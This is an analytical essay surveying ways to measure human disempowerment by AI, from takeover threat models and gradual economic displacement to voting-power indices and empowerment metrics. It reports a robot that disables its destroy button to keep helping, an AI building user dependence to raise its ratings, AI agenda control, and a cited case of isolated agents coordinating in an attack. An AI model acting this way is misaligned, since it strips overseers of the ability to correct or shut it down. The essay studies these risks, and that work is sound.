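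In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) assumes that AI systems will acquire a great deal of power and asks whether humans would lose theirs as a result. Bales, a philosopher, doubts that AI systems will seek power insatiably but thinks the possibility is worth examining. He considers only takeovers, in which AI systems actively seize power, and sets aside cases in which a few people use AI to seize power from everyone else or the world becomes too complex for people to understand and shape.

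Bales argues that a takeover could disempower humans in three ways. One is *domination*, which is illegitimate power over someone. Some power over people is legitimate. A good basketball coach decides how the players train and who plays where, but she does so with their consent and to develop their skills, so it would be odd to say she disempowers them. Power is plausibly illegitimate when its holder can use it against the interests of the people subject to it. An AI system could therefore dominate people just by being able to control them, even if it never interfered. Bales thinks this is likely if AI systems become as capable and as well placed as he assumes, so he concentrates on whether they would use such power.

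*Incapacitation* is the loss of people's ability to build good lives for themselves, with food, shelter, friends and meaningful things to do. This is a loss of "power to". *Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. It concerns the species rather than individuals. If one human dictator decided everything, most people would have no say, but humanity would not be disenfranchised in Bales's sense, because a human would still be deciding.

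These losses can occur separately. Bales imagines that humans keep most of the Earth's resources and run a flourishing society there, while AI systems take over the rest of the Milky Way and build a galaxy-wide civilisation. The AI systems might leave the Earth alone because they care a little about people, or because people have weapons that would make an attack not worthwhile. Nobody is incapacitated in this scenario, but humans have no say in most of what happens.

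Bales's definition compares the influence humans have with the influence they would otherwise have had. Humans have no say over the rest of the galaxy now, so the galaxy case is a loss only if, without the AI systems, they would eventually have settled the galaxy or decided what happened there. Bales leaves it somewhat open whether to call this case disempowerment, since he thinks the answer depends partly on how bad it would be.

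### Why an AI system's gain need not be a loss

Bales objects that a quick argument for expecting disempowerment uses "power" in two senses. The argument is that AI systems will gain power, and that whenever one party gains power, another loses it. The second premise is true of domination, because nobody can dominate without dominating somebody. But instrumental convergence, the usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power, concerns "power to" do things, which one party can gain without anyone losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may become rich, and the patients she cures can also do more than before.

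Bales avoids calling power zero-sum, because that would require a common unit in which gains and losses cancel out. Measuring power as a share of a total would supply such a unit, but only by definition.

Bales repairs the argument in two ways, one of which relies on domination. An AI system might seek power over people because their work is useful to it, or because people left to themselves might shut it down or build a rival. This requires the system's capability to fall in what Bales calls a *Goldilocks zone*. A system that is too weak can't control people, while a sufficiently capable one may not benefit from their work or be threatened by them. If no system ever falls between these extremes, none will have these reasons to control people.

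Whether force works better than trade also matters. People would resist force, perhaps with the help of AI systems they still controlled, and an AI system that wants their labour could pay them instead. Working for an AI system might increase what people can do. Bales notes that rich countries and institutions can use trade to exercise power over others, so AI systems might do the same, but then one has to explain how the economic relationship disempowers people.

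The other repair does not require control over anybody. To do more, an AI system will need money, land, energy and factories, and it can get some of these only by leaving less for others. It may also use its power to change the world in ways that make it harder for people to live in. This argument does not need a Goldilocks zone, since a system could take resources from people who pose no threat to it and have nothing to offer.

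How much people would lose depends on the scope of the system's goals. A *broadly scoped* goal covers long periods and large scales, such as making as much money as possible with no time limit. An example of a narrowly scoped goal is advising, within the next minute, on whether to make a particular trade. A system with narrow goals needs few resources and has little reason to direct civilisation. Bales adds that many such systems could still collectively strip people of resources, as locusts strip a field.

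He ends with ten claims that matter for whether AI takeover would radically disempower humans:

- *Goals*: some AI systems will pursue goals, and some of those goals will be broadly scoped. Humans will lack the control needed to make the goals compatible with human flourishing, and the goals will give the systems a reason to seek power.
- *Capability*: some of these systems will be far better than humans at the relevant tasks. They will outnumber humans, and humans will voluntarily hand them substantial power.
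- *Circumstances*: the Goldilocks zone exists, force works better than cooperation, and AI systems will seek power in situations where getting it disempowers others.

Humans could lose power without all of these claims being true, and even together the claims would not guarantee it. Bales finds the existing arguments for the strongest claims speculative and considers the matter unsettled. The last of his ten claims is that AI systems will gain power at others' expense. A measure of power would have to detect this, but none of the claims concerns how to measure power.

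### A smaller share of a larger economy

People could also lose influence without any AI system trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on human work and thought, so they cannot neglect people completely. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP pays for labour.

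If AI systems can do most work better or more cheaply, both influences weaken. Companies that keep humans in charge lose out to those that don't. Wages shrink, so people have less to spend, and a strike no longer stops production. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Each change also makes the others harder to resist, because companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent disempowerment.

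Kulveit and colleagues use "disempowerment" to mean both a loss of relative influence and a loss of absolute options. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay well off, perhaps because they own capital or receive a basic income, but AI systems control a growing share of resources and make a growing share of decisions. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet even basic needs in an economy that looks rich. The researchers consider the relative form less extreme but still an enormous loss of human potential, even if nobody's quality of life falls.

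Their general description of disempowered humans is stricter. It covers people who are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". This describes an amount of power, and people with a small share of the economy do not automatically meet it, since the owners of 2% of a vast economy could still command many resources.

A relative loss of income can become an absolute one. Suppose people's income is 100 and makes up the whole economy. The economy then grows to 10,000, while people's income grows only to 200. Their share has fallen from 100% to 2%. If the prices of manufactured goods stay the same, people can buy twice as many as before, but they can buy less of anything whose price has more than doubled.

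Land is different because its supply is fixed. Suppose people and AI systems all spend a tenth of their income on it. People used to be the only buyers, so they spent 10 and got all the land. They now have twice the goods and spend 20 on land, but total spending on land has risen to 1,000, so they get only 2% of it. Kulveit and colleagues describe this mechanism when they warn that AI systems might outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials.

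People's share of income therefore matters most for rivalrous goods. Political influence may be one of them, because only one version of a law can pass, and the side that spends more on lobbying may get the version it wants. People's share of income matters much less for goods that an economy can produce in any quantity.

In Bales's terms, absolute disempowerment is a form of incapacitation, while relative disempowerment is closer to disenfranchisement. A single number is unlikely to measure both, because people's purchasing power in the example doubles while their share of the economy falls by 98%.

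### Who can settle a decision

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, take an approach much closer to the theory of voting power. Their model, published by RAND, uses social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups make decisions. It describes a decision by its *decisive coalitions*, which is another name for winning coalitions, and proposes three metrics for tracking them over time:

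- the distribution of decisive coalitions, or which groups can settle a decision
- the size of minimal coalitions, or how many members have to agree
- the composition of minimal coalitions, or how many of those members are humans and how many are AI systems.

Moon and Boudreaux also describe three pathways by which AI reduces human agency. In *human disenfranchisement*, fewer humans have a role in decisions. This is narrower than Bales's use of the word, since it can happen in a single office. In *AI enfranchisement*, AI systems join the groups that make decisions. In *AI agenda control*, AI systems shape which options reach the humans who decide.

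A committee of five humans that decides by majority can illustrate how the metrics respond. The figures here are a new calculation that treats the committee as a simple game:

| Arrangement | Decisive coalitions | Minimal coalitions | Members in each | Humans in each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five humans vote | 16 of 32 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Two humans lose their votes | 4 of 8 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Four AI systems join the five humans | 256 of 512 | 126 | 5 | 1 to 5 |
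| An AI system decides which motions reach the five humans | 16 of 64 | 10 | 4 | 3 |

When two humans lose their votes, the minimal coalitions get smaller but remain entirely human. When four AI systems join, the minimal coalitions grow to five members, and only one of the 126 is entirely human, with an average of 5 × 5/9 ≈ 2.8 humans per coalition. An analyst would need to track both the size and the composition of minimal coalitions to see the effects of both changes.

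Agenda control is harder to detect. The last row counts the AI system as a player, like the chair who could keep motions from a vote. If the analyst models only the final vote, all the figures are the same as in the first row. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this pathway the subtlest of the three, because people never learn about the options the AI system excluded.

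Even the last row understates the problem when there are more than two options. Suppose the committee has to appoint one of ten candidates, and an AI system draws up a shortlist of two. The humans still have every vote, and any three of them can decide between the two people on the list, but they settle only one of the 45 possible comparisons between pairs of candidates.

### One coalition that decides everything

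The model has a *terminal state*, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring how far a society or organisation is from this state. Boudreaux gives three reasons people might be unable to leave it: the AI systems in control would have to agree to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to take over, and removing AI systems from many institutions at once would be costly and complicated.

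Neither RAND's summary of the model nor the interview mentions a power index, although a list of decisive coalitions is enough to calculate Shapley–Shubik or Banzhaf values. Calculating them for the terminal state shows why an index should be used carefully here.

Suppose the single minimal coalition has m members. Nothing passes unless all of them agree, so they have equal shares, as under any unanimity rule:

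Shapley–Shubik index of each member = 1/m,

and everyone outside the coalition has 0. If the coalition consists of one human and two AI systems, the human scores 1/3. In the original committee of five humans she scored only 1/5, so her index has risen although the decision is now as concentrated as the model allows.

Her absolute Banzhaf value has fallen from 3/8 to 1/4. In the committee of five, she was pivotal when exactly two of the other four voted yes, which has probability 6/16 = 3/8. In the terminal state, she is pivotal only when both AI systems vote yes, which has probability 1/4. The other four humans have lost all their power by both measures, and the humans' combined Shapley–Shubik index has fallen from 1 to 1/3. To measure what happened to humans as a group, an analyst therefore has to add up their values, and even the sum doesn't show that four of the five people are now dummies.

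The human's high score is partly justified, because she can veto anything. But she cannot give the other humans their votes back unless both AI systems agree. Describing the terminal state as the end of human agency assumes either that the coalition contains no humans or that a veto isn't enough for agency.

The terminal state can arise without AI. A dictatorship also has a single minimal coalition, as does a committee of humans that decides everything by unanimity. The terminal state measures how concentrated or rigid decision-making has become, and we can tell whether humans have lost control to AI systems only from who is in the coalition.

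Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider requiring a minimum number of humans in the decisive coalitions for high-stakes matters such as democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure. Requiring at least one human would prevent AI systems from acting alone, but it would not guarantee that humans could get anything done. If every decision needed the agreement of all ten AI systems and at least one human, the humans could block any proposal by all refusing it, but they could never pass one that an AI system opposed. In Coleman's terms, the requirement protects people's power to prevent action but not their power to initiate it.

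The coalitions in a real organisation may also differ from those in its rules. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override an AI system's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks the system handles. These trends seem useful, but the override rate may fall either because people have stopped thinking about the recommendations or because the recommendations have improved. The test is whether people could still reject a bad recommendation, as with the committee member who always followed a consultant's advice. RAND researchers are developing *agency audits* to assess how new AI models affect human decision-making.

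### Power among humans and institutions

Since a small group of people can also form the terminal coalition, it is useful to track how AI shifts power among humans. *The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert et al., 2025) outlines a composite measure for this purpose. The measure would compare groups that shape AI or are affected by it, such as technology companies, governments, researchers and civil society, but would not include AI systems as a group.

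The index would combine several dimensions of power. An actor's *bases* are its resources, its *means* are the ways it can use them to influence others, its *scope* is the range of behaviour it can affect, and its *degree* is how likely it is to succeed. Kim and colleagues have not yet calculated any scores. They propose that a panel of experts settle the index's exact content over several rounds of consultation.

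Such an index could show that a few companies were gaining power over everybody else. Bales sets this possibility aside, and counting the humans in a coalition would not reveal it. But if the index recorded only disparities between human groups, it would not detect AI systems gaining power at the expense of all those groups equally.

### How many goals people can reach

Heitzig and Potham measure how much power people have left, regardless of how much AI systems have gained. They propose that AI systems should aim to increase human power instead of maximising a reward for some task. They introduced a measure for this purpose in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), then revised the theory and derived more of it from axioms in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026).

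A *goal* is a set of states of the world that a person might want to bring about. In the revised theory, a person's *capability* C for a goal is 1 if the world is already in one of those states. Otherwise, it is γ times the expected capability at the next step, where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. Capability is the probability that the person will reach the goal, reduced somewhat for delay. The calculation uses a model of how people actually behave, including their mistakes, and takes the AI system's policy as given.

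Her individual power I combines her capabilities for all the goals she might have:

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ.

Here ζ is a number above 1, and Heitzig and Potham favour 2. If a person can choose among k goals and reach any of them for certain, her power is log₂ k bits. Two goals give her 1 bit, four give 2 and 64 give 6. The logarithm makes power add up across independent situations. Someone with two options in one situation and four in another has eight combinations, or 1 + 2 = 3 bits.

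The exponent ζ gives more weight to outcomes that a person can bring about reliably. Suppose she can toss either of two fair coins, and the four possible results lead to four different outcomes. She can give any one of these outcomes a probability of 1/2. With ζ = 2, the sum is 4 × (1/2)² = 1, so her power is 0 bits. A choice between two certain outcomes would give her 1 bit.

Because capability depends on what people can do in practice, the measure handles the remote control with unlabelled buttons better than standard POWER does. Suppose the possible goals are the 99 final outcomes, as the 2025 version allows. If the holder knows what the buttons do, her power is log₂ 99, or about 6.6 bits. If she doesn't, she reaches any particular goal with probability 1/99, and her power is log₂(99 × 1/99²), or about −6.6 bits. Negative values do not occur in the revised theory, because it also requires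 the present state of the world to satisfy at least one possible goal.

For the same reason, an AI system that used the measure would not give people as many options as possible. Suppose someone is twenty times as likely to pick the option she wants as any other single option. Adding options gives her more goals to choose from but makes her less likely to pick the one she wants. With ζ = 2, Heitzig and Potham's formula puts the ideal number of options at 20 − 1 = 19.

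### Protecting the least powerful

To combine the power of several people, Heitzig and Potham use the formula

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where the sum runs over all humans and ξ determines how strongly the measure penalises inequality. With ξ = 1, a person with no bits contributes 1 to the sum, a person with one bit contributes 1/2, and a very powerful person contributes almost nothing. Because of the minus sign, a smaller sum means more aggregate power.

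Suppose two people have four bits between them:

| First person | Second person | Sum | Aggregate power P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 2 bits | 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 3 bits | 1 bit | 1/8 + 1/2 = 5/8 | 0.68 |
| 4 bits | 0 bits | 1/16 + 1 = 17/16 | −0.09 |

The equal split is best. With ξ = 1, P cannot exceed the power of the least powerful person, however much power the others have.

The measure gives special but limited protection to a person's last choice between two options. If two people have one bit each, the sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. Taking away one person's bit raises her contribution to 1, so no gain for the other person can compensate. With three people who have one bit each, however, the sum is 3/2. If one loses her bit and the other two rise to three bits each, the sum falls to 1 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 5/4, and aggregate power goes up.

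In general, the last bit cannot be traded for gains to k others who start with one bit each if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. Setting ξ to 10 protects it against gains for up to 1,023 people, and protecting it against gains for eight billion would require a ξ of about 33. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that such a strong aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but defend it with the idea that everyone should have some minimal rights.

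They then aggregate P over time and over uncertain outcomes in a similar way, so that an AI system has reason not to sacrifice people's power in one period for another, or gamble with it. In a first test, a simulated robot shared a small grid with one human, and a locked door blocked the human's way. The robot did not know where the human wanted to go, so it treated every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. This supports the basic idea, but with only one human the test could not show how the aggregation works.

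### When an AI system gains power and people do too

These formulas don't include the AI system's own power. P stays the same if the system acquires a thousand new options and people can still reach the same goals, but it falls if the system takes people's land or blocks what they try to do. P therefore depends on how the system affects people, but it doesn't measure their share of total power.

Heitzig and Potham expect that an AI system designed to empower people might inadvertently gain even more power than they do. For example, it might tell people everything its research found, but only the system could understand and use some of the results. Heitzig and Potham consider it debatable whether such power-seeking is a problem if humans gain power too. This contradicts the view that a fall in humans' share of power is bad in itself, but it is compatible with Kulveit and colleagues' worry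 that a falling share will eventually reduce people's absolute power.

The remark is persuasive if people's power is secure. But suppose a person can reach 64 goals with an AI system's help and only two without it. The measure gives her 6 bits while the system helps, but she would drop to 1 bit if it stopped. Heitzig and Potham suggest reducing this dependence by making the AI system plan as if there were a small probability that it would start acting at random or even try to minimise human power.

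People may also want to end the arrangement. In Heitzig and Potham's analysis of a robot with a pause button and a destroy button, the robot usually leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because its destruction would permanently end its help. They are not sure this is undesirable, since the robot disables the button only when doing so increases aggregate human power. But a system that decides whether people may get rid of it has power over them in a matter where its calculations could conflict with their interests. By Bales's standard, it could dominate people even if they can reach more of their goals than ever before.

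## The measures compared on test cases

A measure tracks human disempowerment if it falls when, and only when, people suffer the losses described by Bales, Kulveit et al., and Moon and Boudreaux. The eight small cases below test a human's share of power, her absolute Banzhaf value β and her POWER against this standard. In yes-or-no votes, POWER is again 1/2 + β/6. All the figures are new calculations.

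### AI systems that join a vote

Three humans who decide by majority each have a β of 1/2, a share of 1/3 and a POWER of 7/12, or 0.583. In the first case, two AI systems join with one vote each, and a motion needs three votes out of five. Each member then has a β of 3/8. Each human's POWER falls to 0.563 and her share to 1/5, so the humans' combined share falls from 1 to 3/5.

All three measures fall, as they should if AI enfranchisement reduces human agency. But if the two new members were human, each original member's β and POWER would fall by the same amount, while the combined human share would stay at 1. If what matters is humanity's loss of say in decisions, which Bales calls disenfranchisement, the share is the better measure here.

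A defender of the absolute measure can reply that a fall from 1 to 3/5 exaggerates the loss. Three humans who agree still have three votes out of five, so they can pass or block anything. The AI systems can overrule a human majority only when the humans split two to one (probability 3/4) and both AI systems side with the minority (probability 1/4), which happens in 3/16 of votes. This never happened before, so the humans have lost some control, but less than two fifths of it.

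POWER falls by less than 4%, but only because it includes luck. The part of POWER above 1/2 falls by a quarter, from 1/12 to 1/16, as β does.

These figures assume that the two AI systems vote independently. Two copies of the same model probably would not, because they would tend to react to a proposal in the same way. They might also coordinate on purpose. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated had communicated on a message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

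In the second case, the two AI systems always vote as a bloc, so the rule becomes [3; 2, 1, 1, 1]. The bloc needs only one human's vote to pass a motion. A human is pivotal only if the other two humans both vote against the bloc, which happens in 2 of 8 cases, so her β falls to 1/4 and her POWER to 0.542. The bloc is pivotal unless all three humans agree, so its β is 3/4. This equals the two AI systems' total when they voted separately (3/8 + 3/8), because merging two players doesn't change the sum of their absolute power.

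Anyone who tracked only the AI systems' absolute power would therefore miss the change. The shares show it, since the bloc has 1/2 and the humans' combined share falls from 3/5 to 1/2. The humans' absolute values also show it, falling by a third. The fall by a third seems closer to what happened, because the AI systems now overrule a human majority in 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8 of votes, twice as often as before.

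Real AI systems may fall somewhere between independence and perfect coordination. Let q be the probability that the two vote the same way. If they do, a human is pivotal when both other humans vote the opposite way, which has probability 1/4. If they don't, their votes cancel out, and she is pivotal when the other two humans disagree, which has probability 1/2. Her overall probability of being pivotal is

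q × 1/4 + (1 − q) × 1/2 = 1/2 − q/4.

This gives 3/8 for independent AI systems and 1/4 for a bloc. If the two always disagreed, the result would be 1/2, the same as if they had never joined.

The gap between the formal rule and actual voting grows with the number of copies. If four AI systems join the three humans, each human has a β of 20/64, or about 0.31, under the formal rule, and the humans have a combined share of 3/7. But if the four systems always vote alike, they control four of the seven votes and the humans are dummies, whose votes never change the outcome. An index calculated from the seven separate seats would still put the humans' share at 43%. Defenders of either index can fairly answer that the mistake is in the list of players, but someone then has to find out which AI systems act as a single player.

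*Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, a forum post, raises the same problem for society as a whole. It argues that a corporation can design its AI systems to share information and strategies, while personal AI systems that serve people with different goals may struggle to cooperate. A commenter replies that personal AI systems with shared values could coordinate much better than human negotiators do. Such coordination would help a good deal, since three humans who vote as a bloc control the committee of five whatever the AI systems do.

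### Options that one side gains or everyone loses

The third case is the warehouse example, in which an AI system's options multiply while the manager's stay the same. If each party's options are permanent futures for its own affairs, the manager's POWER stays at 10/11, or 0.909. Her power is also unchanged under Tarsney's inclusion ordering, because she can bring about the same lotteries as before. A Banzhaf value requires a decision rule. If she alone decides about her own affairs, her β is 1 before and after the change.

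Her share falls, but how far depends on what one takes a share of:

| Quantity | Manager | AI system, before → after | Manager's share, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of options | 10 | 10 → 100 | 0.50 → 0.09 |
| Bits, log₂ of the number of options | 3.3 | 3.3 → 6.6 | 0.50 → 0.33 |
| POWER | 0.909 | 0.909 → 0.990 | 0.50 → 0.48 |

An analyst can count swings or orderings under a voting rule, but has to choose a unit when there is no vote. In this example, the manager loses nearly all of their power or almost none, depending on the unit chosen.

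Several of the indicators that Kulveit and colleagues propose are shares of this kind, such as AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make, and the proportion of widely consumed content that AI systems create. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that many such proposals don't separate empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. If everyone used AI to write all their code, the human share of programming would fall to zero, but people might be able to build far more software than before.

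The best reply in defense of shares is that many options are moves in a contest, where the outcome depends on relative strength. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* gives the example of suing a large corporation when both sides rely on AI and the corporation can afford a much better system. Suppose a person's chance of winning equals her fraction of the two sides' combined legal strength. At first both have a strength of 10, so her chance is 1/2. Her strength then doubles to 20, but the corporation's grows to 180, so her chance falls to 20/200 = 1/10.

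Her POWER also falls, from 0.583 to 0.517, although she can still sue and her own tools have improved. Suppose, as before, that her rewards for winning and losing are independent and uniform. Half the time she prefers to lose, and she can then drop the case. When she prefers to win, she succeeds with probability p. She therefore gets the outcome she prefers with probability 1/2 + p/2, and her POWER is 1/2 + p/6.

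So the share matters in a contest because it determines what she can achieve, but in the manager's case, nothing the AI system does with its new options affects the manager's options. Kulveit and colleagues' relative disempowerment covers both cases. It is easier to see as a loss in the contest, unless one thinks that people are entitled to a certain share of control over the future regardless of what they can do with it.

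In the fourth case, everyone loses options equally. Suppose an accident destroys infrastructure that the manager and the AI system both depend on, leaving each with only two of ten futures. Each one's POWER falls from 10/11 to 2/3, but the manager's share stays at 1/2 in all three units, and her β stays at 1 because she still decides alone among the remaining futures. One can see the loss without a distribution of goals, because everything she can still bring about was also possible before.

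The Banzhaf measure does fall if people lose the ability to decide things together, as when a committee switches to unanimity. For the three humans and two independent AI systems, that switch lowers each member's β from 3/8 to 1/16 and POWER from 0.563 to 0.510, while the humans' combined share remains 3/5.

A share of power is useful for distinguishing a transfer of power to AI from an accident that hurts everyone equally. But under Kulveit and colleagues' general description, people who can no longer command resources or influence outcomes are disempowered, even if their share is constant and the AI systems around them are no better off.

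### An AI system that defers

In the fifth case, an AI system could overrule a human but does not. Suppose a woman used to decide alone whether each motion passed. An AI system now has the only vote, and it votes however she asks. Under the new rule she is a dummy, so her share and her β fall from 1 to 0. But given the system's current policy, she can still get whichever outcome she prefers, so her POWER stays at 2/3, the figure for a dictator.

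On Bales's account, the system may dominate her even though it never interferes. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) builds a similar idea into a formal measure, defining a person's power as the value she can guarantee herself whatever an AI adviser says. The definition follows the philosopher Philip Pettit's view of freedom as non-domination, on which being subject to someone else's arbitrary will makes a person less free even if they never exercise it.

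In Oberman's simplest example, a person repeatedly chooses between a hard task that she values at 1 and an easy one that she values at 0. She follows the AI system's advice a fraction ε of the time and otherwise does the hard task. At worst, the system always recommends the easy task, which leaves her with an average of 1 − ε per round. If ε is 0.8, she can guarantee herself only 0.2, even if the system always recommends the hard task and she actually gets 1. The woman whose AI system casts the only vote is like someone with an ε of 1, who can guarantee nothing.

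Oberman rejects POWER because it depends on a distribution over goals and because it counts the value of outcomes a person happens to get as well as her ability to change them. The second complaint is the same as the one about luck. But his overall index of disempowerment also takes good behaviour into account. It adds the value lost because the AI system has already steered the world to a worse state to the value the person can no longer guarantee, then subtracts a credit for what a benevolent system actually gives her above the guarantee. With an ε of 0.8 and a system that always recommends the hard task, the index is 0 + 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. So even on his approach, the answer depends on the measure used, since the person has lost 0.8 in guaranteed value but the index is zero.

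A defender of POWER can reply that nearly everyone would count as powerless if we assumed the worst about everybody else. A restaurant customer can't guarantee that the cook won't poison her, but we don't usually conclude that she is unable to have dinner. Heitzig and Potham's metric of human power similarly takes into account people's expectations about how others will behave. On this view, people's power depends on how likely the AI system is to keep deferring.

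Suppose the system defers to the woman with probability d and otherwise votes by coin flip. She then gets the outcome she prefers with probability d + (1 − d)/2 = 1/2 + d/2, so her POWER is 1/2 + d/6. This is 0.667 if the system always defers, 0.650 if it defers 90% of the time and 0.500 if it never does. Her β is 0 in all three cases, although her life might be very different in each. POWER is therefore a better guide than β to what she can expect, though β is the better guide to what she is entitled to.

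Neither figure distinguishes an AI system that does what she asks from one that ignores her requests but correctly guesses what she wants. She gets the better outcome either way, so her POWER is 2/3 in both situations. *Empowerment*, a measure from information theory, does distinguish them. It is based on how much we can learn from a person's actions about what happens next. She has one bit of empowerment if the system obeys her, because her request determines the outcome of a yes-or-no decision, and none if it acts on its own guesses, because her request then makes no difference.

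*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) uses empowerment for a related reason. Some measures of harm depend only on which states of the world remain reachable, so they don't fall if an assistant makes a bystander's own actions ineffective while other agents can still bring those states about. But empowerment doesn't show whether a system obeys a person because it must or because it currently chooses to.

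That difference seems decisive here. If the woman can switch the system off and take back the vote, the decision rule should include this, and she was never a dummy. If she can't, her POWER of 2/3 depends entirely on the system continuing to act in her favour. The share and β then fit the accounts of domination better, although POWER correctly reflects that she has not yet lost any outcome she wanted.

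### A veto that nobody uses

In the sixth case, a motion passes only if a human and an AI system both support it. Each has a share of 1/2, a β of 1/2 and a POWER of 0.583. If the human starts approving every motion, the AI system in practice decides alone, but none of these figures changes, because none depends on her own behaviour.

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, imagines this on a national scale. Elections continue and representatives ratify what algorithms recommend, but systems that people can't follow have already made the real decisions. An index based on formal votes would not detect any of the loss of power in this hypothetical scenario.

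*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of people's conversations with AI assistants, also defines *situational disempowerment* in a way that could cover the case. This kind of disempowerment "concerns outcomes, not capacities". For example, an assistant might pressure someone into the view that economic needs should override environmental protection. If this view conflicts with her values and she acts on it, she is disempowered in that situation, even though she is as capable as before.

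Braham and Holler's view of power as an ability supports the opposite conclusion. A human who could say no but doesn't want to still has a veto. This seems right if she reads each proposal and agrees with it. But if she has stopped reading them, her veto would not protect her against a bad one, and it would be odd to call her as powerful as an attentive reviewer.

The version of POWER that Turner and colleagues proposed for imperfect agents, which uses the policy a person would actually follow, can separate these two people. Suppose the human votes for every motion she would like, but notices and rejects only a fraction r of those she would dislike. The AI system votes yes half the time, independently of what she wants:

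- If she would like the motion, it passes when the system votes yes, so she gets her way with probability 1/2.
- If she would dislike it, it fails when the system votes no, or when the system votes yes and she rejects it, so she gets her way with probability 1/2 + r/2.

Averaging the two gives 1/2 + r/4, and her POWER is then 1/2 + r/12. An attentive reviewer has an r of 1 and the original POWER of 0.583. A reviewer who approves everything without looking has an r of 0 and a POWER of 0.500, the same as a dummy.

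One can estimate r by experiment. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests sending human overseers examples that they should flag and checking whether they do. An overseer who caught one planted example in ten would have a POWER of about 0.508. Such a test gives much better evidence than a low override rate does. A commenter on the post warns that these tests mostly find the failures that testers expect and miss institutional ones. For instance, an overseer might notice a problem but not report it for fear of liability.

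The value of r can also change over time. In Oberman's model, reliance on advice grows with use, and users who rely on an AI system more also rate its answers more highly. A system that aims for high ratings may therefore have a reason to encourage dependence. In one example, a message that builds dependence costs the system 0.1 in approval now but raises reliance by 0.01, which adds 0.01 to approval in every later round. If each round counts 5% less than the one before, the gain over n later rounds is

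0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ) = 0.19 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ).

In a session of fifteen rounds, a first message can benefit the system in the fourteen rounds that follow. The gain is 0.097, which is less than the system loses by sending the message. In a session of sixteen rounds the gain is 0.102, which is more than the loss. One extra round therefore changes the system's best strategy from simply answering to building dependence. Oberman chose these numbers as an illustration, so the exact threshold means little. But the example shows how an overseer could become less likely to use her veto without any change in the rule or in the system's goals. A test of r at the start would not detect this.

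In his interview with RAND, Boudreaux says he writes down his own ideas before asking an AI model anything, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him.

### Options that never reach the vote

In the seventh case, three humans still decide by majority, but an AI system chooses which motions they vote on. In the final vote, each human's β is still 1/2, and the humans' combined share is still 1.

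If the AI system counts as a player, a human is pivotal only when the system supports the motion and the other two humans disagree. Her β therefore falls to 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 and her POWER to 0.542. The AI system is pivotal when at least two humans are in favour, so its β is 1/2. The humans' combined share falls to 1/2 under Shapley–Shubik and to 3/5 under the normalised Banzhaf index. The results on all the measures are now consistent with Moon and Boudreaux's claim that agenda control reduces human agency.

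This repair works for yes-or-no motions, but an AI system that draws up a shortlist has more room to influence the result. Suppose one human has to appoint one of ten candidates, and her rewards for them are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. If she can choose freely, her POWER is 10/11. An AI system then picks two of the ten, and she chooses between them. She still has the only vote, so her share and her β in the final decision are both 1. Her POWER depends on how the system makes its list:

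| How the AI system picks two candidates | Human's POWER |
|---|---|
| The two she likes best | 10/11 = 0.909 |
| At random | 2/3 = 0.667 |
| To get its own preferred candidate appointed | 6/11 = 0.545 |
| The two she likes least | 2/11 = 0.182 |

In the third row, the system knows her preferences, and its own are unrelated to hers. It can list its favourite candidate with the one she likes least, and she will choose its favourite, unless they are the same candidate. That has probability 1/10, and the system then lists its two favourites and she chooses its second favourite. Either way, the person she appoints is equally likely to hold any place in her ranking from second-worst to best. Her average reward is therefore 6/11, only slightly better than the 1/2 from a random appointment.

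The AI system gets 10/11 with probability 9/10 and 9/11 with probability 1/10, for an average of 0.9. It casts no vote, yet it does almost as well as it would if it could appoint anyone it liked. Boudreaux tells RAND that humans would no longer be in charge once AI had shaped all the options that reach them. That is nearly true here, even though the human makes every final decision.

POWER has the clear advantage in this case, but only if the analyst knows about all ten candidates. Someone who sees only shortlists of two will calculate 2/3 every time, however the system chose them. A defender of the voting indices could include the choice of shortlist in a more detailed game, but it would no longer be a simple game, and comparing outcomes, as Napel and Widgrén do, would be more natural than counting swings.

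### The same human share in fewer hands

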